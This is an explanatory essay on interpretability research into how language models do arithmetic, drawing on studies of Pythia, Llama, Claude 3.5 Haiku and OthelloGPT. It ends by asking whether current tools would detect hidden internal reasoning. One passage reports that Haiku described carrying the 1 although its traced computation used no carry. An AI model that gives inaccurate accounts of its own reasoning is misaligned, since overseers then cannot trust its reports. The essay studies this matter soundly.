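To check whether a model replaces one arithmetic method with another during training, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many points in its training. The researchers examined a copy every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first copy that did arithmetic reasonably well, to the end of training at step 143,000.

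The final set of rules built up gradually during training. At each earlier stage, neurons that kept their role until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution to performance. Other rules appeared and then disappeared, but they contributed less. Removing the matching neurons hurt performance as much early in training as late, so the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

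This history comes from a model that ended training with 4% accuracy on subtraction and 30% on addition. Llama3-70B, which gets 99% of subtractions right, may have developed differently, but we can't tell from the Pythia results.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a different technique and found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers with 30 million artificial neurons, called *features*. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then altered some of them in Haiku itself to see whether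 the answer changed as expected.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and lead to another feature for a sum near 92. The other path determines the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Haiku answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The features that combine a 6 with a 9 work like a table of one-digit sums, which many people also know by heart. But nothing in the process corresponds to carrying the 1. Instead, the estimate determines the tens. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar, with one kind of rule that narrows the range and another that determines the digits.

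The resemblance could be accidental, since one study analysed neurons and the other analysed features that the researchers had constructed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give some reason to think the choice between neurons and constructed features matters less than people had assumed. To explain how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, they needed about as few neurons as constructed features.

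Haiku also uses these features outside arithmetic problems. The one for 6 + 9 is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is likely to be 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

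That citation contains no explicit addition problem, but to predict the year, Haiku has to use information about when the journal began and add the volume number, all within one forward pass and without writing anything down. This is modest evidence for multi-step internal reasoning, and it comes from the same mechanism that people often cite as evidence against such reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues do not know what leads the model to add in this context.

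They also asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The tracing for that conversation showed the same two paths as before, with no carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation differs from the computation because the model may learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance, and so develops its own methods.

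This is direct evidence for the second part of the hidden-reasoning claim, that a model's text can fail to show how it reasons. The evidence is limited because Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation played no part in producing the answer, and because a person could easily follow the method Haiku didn't report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that models can misdescribe how they calculate, but reports that they can also describe their internal states accurately, if inconsistently.

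### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues tested only arithmetic written in symbols. Models often solve a problem in one form but fail on a reworded version, which could mean that they use different mechanisms for different forms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code.

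Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% as word problems, but many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms. For addition and subtraction, the model performed nearly as well with only the shared neurons, 100 to 500 per layer, kept in its later layers. Removing those neurons greatly reduced its performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

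The researchers then took pairs of numbers that the model handled correctly in one form and wrongly in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Division was less consistent. Activations from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures on problems written in symbols, but results with activations from code varied. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

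Naganna and colleagues conclude that when a model solves a problem in one form but fails in another, the cause is mostly the state of a shared circuit rather than the use of different circuits. The experiment shows that the same neurons can deliver the answer in either form, but it is weaker evidence about where the failed run went wrong. These late neurons write the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run also copies the right answer. The original fault could lie earlier, for instance in how the model extracted the two numbers from a story about apples.

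The neurons' roles also varied more across the three forms than the set of neurons did. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same rule labels in all three forms, although the figure for addition was 54%. The average overlap in labels between two forms was 0.75, where 1 means identical labels and 0 means none in common. Most neurons seem to keep roughly the same role when the form changes.

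### Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

In addition and subtraction, the rules usually combine into an exact answer, but they can fail to when a model compares quantities with units. The reliable way to compare 110 cm with 1.2 m is to convert both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families do this.

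The models were accurate when one quantity was much larger than the other, and less accurate as the two got closer. That alone proves little, because imprecise conversion would have the same effect, so the researchers looked for what best predicts a model's preference for one quantity over the other. They fitted simple linear formulas to the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in preference that each formula accounts for. A comparison is "close" if one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

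| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true difference in size | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Which numeral is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the heuristic cues tested | 0.886 | 0.687 |

When two lengths are close, the true difference between them barely predicts which one the model will choose, but two crude cues, the size of the numeral and the size of the unit, predict it well. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger numeral but a metre is the larger unit. The model appears to weigh the cues against each other, which produces systematic errors when the lengths are similar.

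When the formula used the exact sizes of the same two differences rather than just their direction, its $R^2$ in close comparisons was only 0.063. So the model's preferences depend much more on which numeral and which unit is larger than on how much larger they are.

Sasaki and colleagues also changed the parts of the model's representation that corresponded to the two differences. This steered its answers more reliably than changing the parts that corresponded to the two lengths on a common scale. Changing the lengths still worked better than chance, so the model seems to represent the converted lengths to some extent, but it doesn't rely on them enough to get the close cases right.

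These cues are more like shortcuts than the subtraction rules are. "The larger unit wins" is right for most pairs of lengths that differ greatly but unreliable for other pairs. Each subtraction rule is true wherever it applies, and errors occur mainly when a neuron's behavior doesn't match its rule.

### What the researchers conclude, and the limits they state

Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation. The model has memorised many rules, but not the answers themselves, and it combines the rules to handle sums it may not have seen before. They think an earlier account, in which models add using wave-like (Fourier) components of numbers, describes only part of this process.

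They also suggest that improving models' mathematical ability may require fundamental changes to how developers train and build them. Their own results give this only weak support, because a larger model can evidently do much better with the same kind of heuristics. Llama3-70B showed much the same mechanism as Llama3-8B, yet it multiplied with 99% accuracy, compared with 84% for the smaller model, although it did worse in division.

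The researchers acknowledge that their method is limited because they chose the types of rule themselves, by looking at activation patterns, naming the ones they recognised, and searching for more of the same. The 9% of important neurons left unclassified may follow rules that nobody thought to look for.

The other stated limit is that all four models treat a number such as 226 as one token, while column subtraction works on single digits. A model that processes digits separately might do something different. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that a model with whole-number tokens has to produce the entire answer in one forward pass, while a model with single-digit tokens has to produce only the next digit and can leave the rest for later passes.

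Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, showed the difference by training small networks to add three-digit numbers. Some networks had to write the answer as one token and others as three, starting with the units. The researchers then tried to read the answer's digits from each network's activations at the equals sign. By the last layer, they could read all three digits in the one-token networks. In the three-token networks they could read only the units digit, and their accuracy on the other two was near chance. The three-token networks worked out one digit at a time because nothing in their training rewarded them for doing more.

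Ordinary text puts the most significant digit first, which makes the digit-by-digit task harder. The answer to 226 − 26 starts with a 2 and the answer to 226 − 27 starts with a 1, so a model has to take the last digits into account before it writes anything. Even so, the result means we cannot assume that Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2, which split numbers into digits, subtract the way Llama 3 does. Yet of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, only about 10% reported how the models they tested divide numbers into tokens.

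However, whole-number tokens are probably not the only reason that models use heuristics. The Qwen3 models in the study of lengths process numbers mostly digit by digit, and they also relied on crude cues, though in a different task. In all of these experiments, the models answered at once. Sasaki and colleagues note that the same methods would be harder to apply to a reasoning model, which may spread the relevant information over many tokens of written work.

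## Is a large set of heuristics different from an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of simple rules, but no general method, in models doing arithmetic. A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of a third. They concluded that all three add with an algorithm that turns numbers into angles.

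### Addition as rotation

The test covered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With some instructions in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J represents numbers by running it on the whole numbers up to 360 and looking for repeating patterns in its activations after the first layer. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different lengths. The short waves that stood out had periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 4, 14 and 24, so it carries information about the last digit. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. The activations for the numbers up to 99 also lay roughly in order along a straight line.

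Each wave corresponds to a clock face. On a clock with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/T$, and the cosine and sine of that angle are its coordinates. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number with one line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

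A fixed matrix converts these nine coordinates into the 4,096 numbers of GPT-J's representation.

To add two numbers on a clock, you add their angles. Two identities from school trigonometry do this with nothing but multiplication, addition and subtraction:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Take 6 + 8 on the clock with period 10, where each unit is 36°. The 6 is at 216° and the 8 at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. Those are the coordinates of 144°, where the 4 sits. The three small circles give these results:

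| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | it ends in 4 or 9 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | it ends in 4 |

The right answer, 14, fits all three rows, but so do 4, 24, 34 and every other number that ends in 4. Ten is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, so adding ten leads back to the same point on each small circle. These circles therefore determine only the last digit, and the size of the answer has to come from the circle with period 100 or from the line.

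On the large circle, 14 is only 3.6° away from 13 and 15, so a little noise could confuse them. But once the last digit is known, the large circle only has to separate 14 from 4 and 24, which are 36° away. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the AI research company Goodfire, suggests that this is why models have small circles, though it calls the question open.

### Do models use the circles?

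Repeating patterns alone are poor evidence of a method. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a collection of text, which involves no model. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a simple classifier could read the last digit from the LSTM's representations no better than chance, while it usually succeeded with the transformer's. Fu and colleagues also proved that a wave is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to work.

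Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's representation of that number with its representation of the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34. A substitute built only from the helix's nine coordinates raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose summary with nine coordinates raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the representation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole representation.

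They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The feed-forward networks of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain the central step, in which two helices become a third. They suspect that the network uses the identities above but could not isolate that computation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to do clock arithmetic and found that small changes in the training settings could lead to a qualitatively different algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods in a large model, and their evidence for it is weaker in Llama than in the other two models. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary in division, in multiplication by 1.5 and in solving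 equations such as x − 7 = 0.

### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B can usually name the month that comes six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, all within one forward pass. It does this instead of going halfway round a circle of twelve months, although it represents the months on such a circle.

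They identified the small part of the representation that carries the result at layer 18 and copied its contents from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from a months question into a sum produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114 for 14), and never produced a month. The copied contents also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September. This suggests that at layer 18 the model had a number that it had not yet turned into a month.

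The same method shows where some wrong answers come from. The model fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?", but when Feucht and colleagues copied the result of such failed questions into a sum, they got the right total (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, the model relies almost entirely on neurons from the same 28. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron in the period-10 group responds similarly to seven months after June, seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00.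 Two others track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gives more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

Goodfire attributes this sharing to the limited number of parameters, which makes it efficient for a network to reuse the same machinery in related tasks. Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size before moving the result around them changed the model's answer. Nobody has yet worked out how the model turns 14 into February, and the neurons come from a single model. Still, the model converts a month to a number, adds and converts back without written work, and each step depends on the one before. This is some evidence for the internal part of the hidden-reasoning claim.

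### One set of neurons, two descriptions

These results mostly do not contradict the bag-of-heuristics account. A neuron that is most active when a sum ends in 4 has a period of 10, and Nikankin and colleagues would have labelled it with a modulo or digit rule. A wave with period 100 rises and falls slowly, so it favours a stretch of neighbouring answers, much as a range rule does. The rule that two even numbers have an even sum also counts as a heuristic.

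Adding up waves also works much like adding up support from rules. The next table shows the heights of four waves that all peak at 14, the answer to 6 + 8. The equal weights are made up to keep the example simple.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
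| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With equal weights, 14 scores only slightly higher than 24. In GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger, which would widen the gap. The tie between 14 and 114 resembles the answers that were 100 too high in the months experiment. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are always small. In ordinary addition, the line in the helix could break the tie.

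Researchers still disagree about how much of the bag of heuristics a single formula can describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons and replaced each one's input with a fitted combination of straight lines and waves. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs, which is a lot for one formula but leaves about a quarter unexplained. Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, such as the one for two identical numbers, don't look like waves. The most likely interpretation is that these models add mainly with a regular family of rules that a formula can describe, plus some irregular ones.

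### A board that nobody described

Addition is an awkward test case because people already know several algorithms for it and may be tempted to look for one of them. OthelloGPT, a small network with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, learned to continue lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training included neither the board nor the rules, yet its top-ranked move is illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

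In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but knowing whose disc is on each one requires tracking every colour change.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained simple classifiers to read the board from the network's activations. The classifiers were right about 75% of the time when labelling squares as black, white or empty, and up to 99.6% of the time when labelling them as belonging to the player about to move, the opponent or nobody. The researchers then altered the activations so that a square changed owner. The network's predictions fitted the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with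 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

So the network builds a representation of the board and uses it to choose moves. It probably has other methods too, because late in a game it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board.

A person would update the board after every move, but a game can last 60 moves and the network has only 8 layers, so it cannot work through the moves one by one. In 2024, researchers found that it uses many local rules instead. One neuron, for example, applies the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule covers only this part of the board, and it is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4. Later layers correct the mistake.

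The rules for choosing legal moves are more accurate. The researchers scored each neuron by F1, a measure that equals 1 only if the neuron is active exactly when one of its patterns is on the board. In the second half of the network, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 across 60,000 positions, each for patterns that make one particular move legal. The researchers counted 1,036 such patterns, and single-move neurons in three of the layers covered 75.2% of them with an F1 above 0.99. Removing one of these neurons usually lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5%, so the network depends little on any single rule. The researchers' best guess was that the network is just a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a succinct algorithm alongside it. They pointed out that a simple program for Othello would never make the network's rare mistakes.

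Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested the idea more broadly by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while removing them made the predictions much worse. The researchers then removed only the neurons for one line that makes a square legal. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of a move to that square fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different line made the same move legal. The neurons are therefore specific to their lines, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that the network has mechanisms they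 have not found.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which describes a bachelor's thesis project, tested whether neurons that seemed to flip discs in a particular direction were enough to do the flipping. The author expected them to be, but with only the matching neurons active, the network did no better than with none, except in later layers, where many neurons matched. The author calls this only "mild evidence" against the bag of heuristics, because the test covered a narrow set of rules and the code may have had a bug. The project also found a more general method than a rule about A4, in attention heads that copy each square's colour from earlier moves and give more weight to recent moves and to those that flipped the square.

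### What a fast adder looks like inside

One reader of the 2024 findings replied that an algorithm running in parallel should look like a large set of local rules, and gave a standard addition circuit as an example.

The slow part of column addition is the carry. To know whether to carry into the fourth column, you need the third, which needs the second, which needs the first. A carry-lookahead adder avoids the wait. For each column it makes two checks at once: whether the two digits add up to ten or more, so that the column creates a carry ($g$), and whether they add up to exactly nine, so that it passes on a carry from the right ($p$). Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Column $i$ then receives a carry if some column to its right creates one and every column in between passes it on:

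$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \left( g_j \wedge p_{j+1} \wedge \dots \wedge p_{i-1} \right)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", and the large $\vee$ means that at least one of the bracketed conditions holds.

Take 347 + 256. The units add up to 13 and create a carry. The tens add up to 9 and would pass one on. The hundreds add up to 5 and do neither. The circuit then makes these checks side by side:

- **Carry into the tens.** Do the units create one? Yes.
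- **Carry into the hundreds.** Do the tens create one? No. Do the units create one and the tens pass it on? Yes.
- **Carry into the thousands.** Do the hundreds create one? No. Do the tens create one and the hundreds pass it on? No. Do the units create one and both other columns pass it on? No.

Each column now adds its digits and any carry and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 6 gives 3, 4 + 5 + 1 gives 0, and 3 + 2 + 1 gives 6. The answer is 603. Longer numbers need more carry checks (six for three-digit numbers, 210 for 20-digit numbers) but no more stages, provided that a single check can cover any number of columns.

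Someone who examined the 20-digit circuit without knowing its design would find 210 rules, such as "column 6 creates a carry and columns 7 to 11 pass it on". Each rule responds to one pattern, and none performs addition on its own. Many would almost never apply. The circuit is a bag of heuristics by the definition used for language models, and it is also an algorithm that always gives the correct answer.

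### Two tests

We cannot tell from the parts which kind of system we have, so any difference must lie in the whole set. The adder differs from an arbitrary collection of rules in two ways.

An algorithm is exact on all inputs. If a collection of rules has gaps, it will fail on some inputs. But exactness is not enough to make something an algorithm, because a stored table of a million answers would also be exact for every pair of whole numbers below 1,000.

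The adder's rules also follow from a short description. The definitions of $g$ and $p$ and the formula for $c_i$ generate every carry check for numbers of any length. The number of checks stays manageable, while a lookup table for 20-digit numbers would need 10⁴⁰ entries. Complexity theorists call a family of circuits *uniform* if one program can generate the circuit for every input size. On this view, an algorithm for a parallel machine is a finite description that generates a fast circuit for every input size.

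None of the networks above passes the first test. Llama3.1-8B gets about 200 of the 10,000 small sums wrong, all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models are less accurate with larger numbers, and OthelloGPT makes rare illegal moves. But inexactness is weak evidence that there is no algorithm, because a network that carries out a sound method with some noise will also make mistakes, and in the months experiment a correct sum led to a wrong answer.

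OthelloGPT seems to pass the second test in one half of its task but not in the other. One sentence generates all the patterns for legal moves: a line runs from the square in any of eight directions, over one or more of the opponent's discs, to one of the player's own. An eight-by-eight board has 336 of these lines along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals, or 1,036 in total. (Of these, 76 are for moves to the four centre squares, which are full from the start, so the neurons probably cover nearer 81% than 75% of the usable patterns.) Those neurons look like a simple loop written out in full, with separate neurons for different squares. The rule about A4, however, is sometimes false, and nobody has found a sentence that generates both it and its counterparts elsewhere on the board.

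Llama's method of addition, taken as a whole, comes closer to being an algorithm, because a list of periods and one rule about angles describe most of what the 28 neurons do. We can't check whether this description holds for numbers of any length, because the model has single tokens only for numbers up to 999.

Failing the second test would not mean that a better solution was available. Another reader tried to find a more algorithmic way for a network of OthelloGPT's shape to follow the game and could not think of much. By the time the network has completed the board for one move, it is too late in the forward pass to use that board to work out the next one. No one knows whether training favours sets of rules with a short description, as the network contains only the separate rules and never the description. The shared neurons for months, hours and sums suggest some pressure towards such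 sets.

Finding heuristics inside a model is weak evidence against hidden reasoning, because we would expect to find simple local rules in a single forward pass whether or not they add up to a sound method.

### If heuristics are enough

Some people accept that models are bags of heuristics but still expect them to become extremely capable. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, calls this the "heuristics hypothesis". It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their results. A network handles new situations by combining its heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

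The post's author cites the arithmetic and Othello findings as support, but leaves open that models can search and plan by using heuristics. Even apparent look-ahead in a chess-playing network might consist of stored patterns several moves long. In this view, larger models improve mainly by learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them. The author was less sure that this would lead to human-level AI, but expected deep networks to remain heuristic for the next ten years, however powerful they became.

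The author also says the hypothesis's main weakness is that some versions of it are unfalsifiable. Almost any computation can be broken down into simple functions if the bag of heuristics is large enough, so these versions are compatible with anything a future system might do. The evidence is also biased, since simple rules are the easiest for researchers to find.

A disagreement in the comments about how GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers illustrates the problem. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl" with a shift of 13. GPT-4 is unusually good at decoding shifts of 13, which are by far the most common online, and it also does better with small shifts than with large ones. One commenter took the better performance on small shifts as evidence of a general procedure that accumulates errors with each step. The author replied that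 heuristics for moving a letter one place would produce the same result if the model had a limited ability to combine them. Both explanations fit the results, and they may describe the same process.

Another commenter argued that the hypothesis would become testable only if it limited what counts as a heuristic. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others in the layers below, or pass on no more than 30 bits of information. The author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger and conceded that it made few concrete predictions without them, but wanted to see more experiments before choosing limits.

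## Would current tools detect deep internal reasoning if it were there?

Researchers who look inside language models often find simple rules, and critics of the hidden-reasoning claim count this as evidence that the models do no deeper reasoning. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the researchers would have noticed deeper reasoning if it existed.

Let $d$ be the chance that current tools would reveal deep internal reasoning in a model that has it. Suppose someone thinks such reasoning is as likely as not, and the tools never report it where it is absent. After a search that finds none, that person's confidence should be

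$$P(\text{reasoning exists} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

Nobody has measured $d$, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the tools would reveal the reasoning one time in five when it is present, finding none lowers a 50% belief that it exists to about 44%. If they would reveal it four times in five, finding none lowers that belief to about 17%.

Many weak searches can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. If five independent searches, each with a one-in-five chance of success, all found nothing, the belief would fall to about 25%. If all five have the same blind spot, so that they succeed or fail together, the belief stays at 44%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what the existing studies have in common.

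### What researchers choose to study

Most of the studies use short tasks, such as the four-token sums with one-token answers. But if a model does something elaborate in its activations, it seems more likely to do it in the middle of a long proof or a large program. Sasaki and colleagues also used only single comparisons, such as 110 cm against 1.2 m, with short answers. When they read some of the output of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they found that it often converted the units correctly in writing, sometimes in both directions, though for easy pairs it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was much larger. The crude cues they found in related models are therefore evidence about immediate answers, and a model that relies on them may still be able to use the proper method.

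Researchers also tend to keep only the prompts that a model gets right. Nikankin and colleagues did this because they wanted to explain how the model succeeds, which is a sensible reason. But the problems that an 8-billion-parameter model can solve immediately are mostly easy. If the model tries a longer method on harder problems and usually fails, the failed attempts are left out of the sample.

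Current tools may also miss reasoning that doesn't fit the researchers' categories. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into five types of rule that they had recognised themselves. Sasaki and colleagues chose their list of cues in advance and combined them in linear formulas, which they acknowledge may miss more complex strategies and interactions between cues. This is a particular problem when testing the claim that models surpass human reasoning, because a method that no person has thought of would not be on anyone's list. It might show up only as an unclassifiable remainder, or as neurons that loosely fit a familiar label.

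Finally, most of the models studied are small. The quantity study used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of the four models in the main arithmetic study had 6 to 8 billion. Outside researchers need a model's weights to do this work, and the leading companies do not publish theirs. Anthropic can examine its own models, but it traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight model at the time. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So the published studies mostly leave out the models in which deep internal reasoning is most likely.

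### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 by drawing an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. They estimate that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are all successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

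The gaps come from how the graphs are built. The researchers trace a second network that imitates Haiku imperfectly. They put the difference into "error nodes", which keep the totals right but can't be interpreted. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns for each prompt instead of modeling how the attention heads produce them. A graph can therefore show what information a head brought from an earlier position but not why the head attended to that position. If the hard part of some piece of reasoning is deciding which earlier facts are relevant, the graph doesn't explain that part.

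The researchers then remove the weaker nodes and connections and group the remaining features by hand. This makes the result readable, but it could easily lose a computation made up of very many small contributions. Lindsey and colleagues call their simplifications subjective, and say their most consistent finding is that the mechanisms are complex even for simple prompts. The two-path account of Haiku's addition is a summary of a much larger mechanism.

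A study of how Haiku writes rhyming poems shows why a failure to find something is hard to interpret. In about half of the poems examined, features for a possible rhyme word were active before Haiku began the line. In the other half, the study found none. We can't tell from the graphs whether Haiku had not planned those lines or whether the second network, used to interpret it, had no features for the words Haiku was planning.

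The figure of a quarter is not an estimate of $d$, because a graph can give insight into a prompt and still miss the deepest part of the computation. But the same method has found multi-step reasoning in Haiku, so it is not limited to simple rules. On safety, Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

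### Several mechanisms can fit the same results

Even when researchers find a mechanism that passes every test, another may pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

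There are at least two ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case.

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
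| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same answer and differ only in their intermediate results, so changing those results inside the network might tell them apart. To test a candidate algorithm, researchers look for neurons that match one of its intermediate results, swap in those neurons' activations from another input, and check whether the network's answer changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. The share of swaps that produce the expected answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and a perfect score is 1.

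Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms for XOR. Both got perfect scores, and each matched the network in several places. They then worked in the opposite direction, first searching for circuits that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons. Many circuits computed XOR without error, and each circuit they interpreted had several consistent interpretations.

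One neuron can have two interpretations. If a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts 1 and 2 as "yes" will conclude that it detects when at least one input is 1, and someone who counts only 2 as "yes" will conclude that it detects when both are.

Nobody knows how serious this problem is in a large model, where listing all the candidate explanations is impossible. It also affects both sides of the dispute, since evidence for a chain of internal steps might fit some other mechanism just as well. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control what a network does. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't settle whether a model uses a bag of heuristics or a general method.

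The quantity study has the same limitation, and Sasaki and colleagues state that neither their methods nor their findings uniquely identify the mechanism. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), the difference between 110 cm and 1.2 m is

$$\log 110 - \log 1.2 + \log 0.01 - \log 1 \approx -0.04$$

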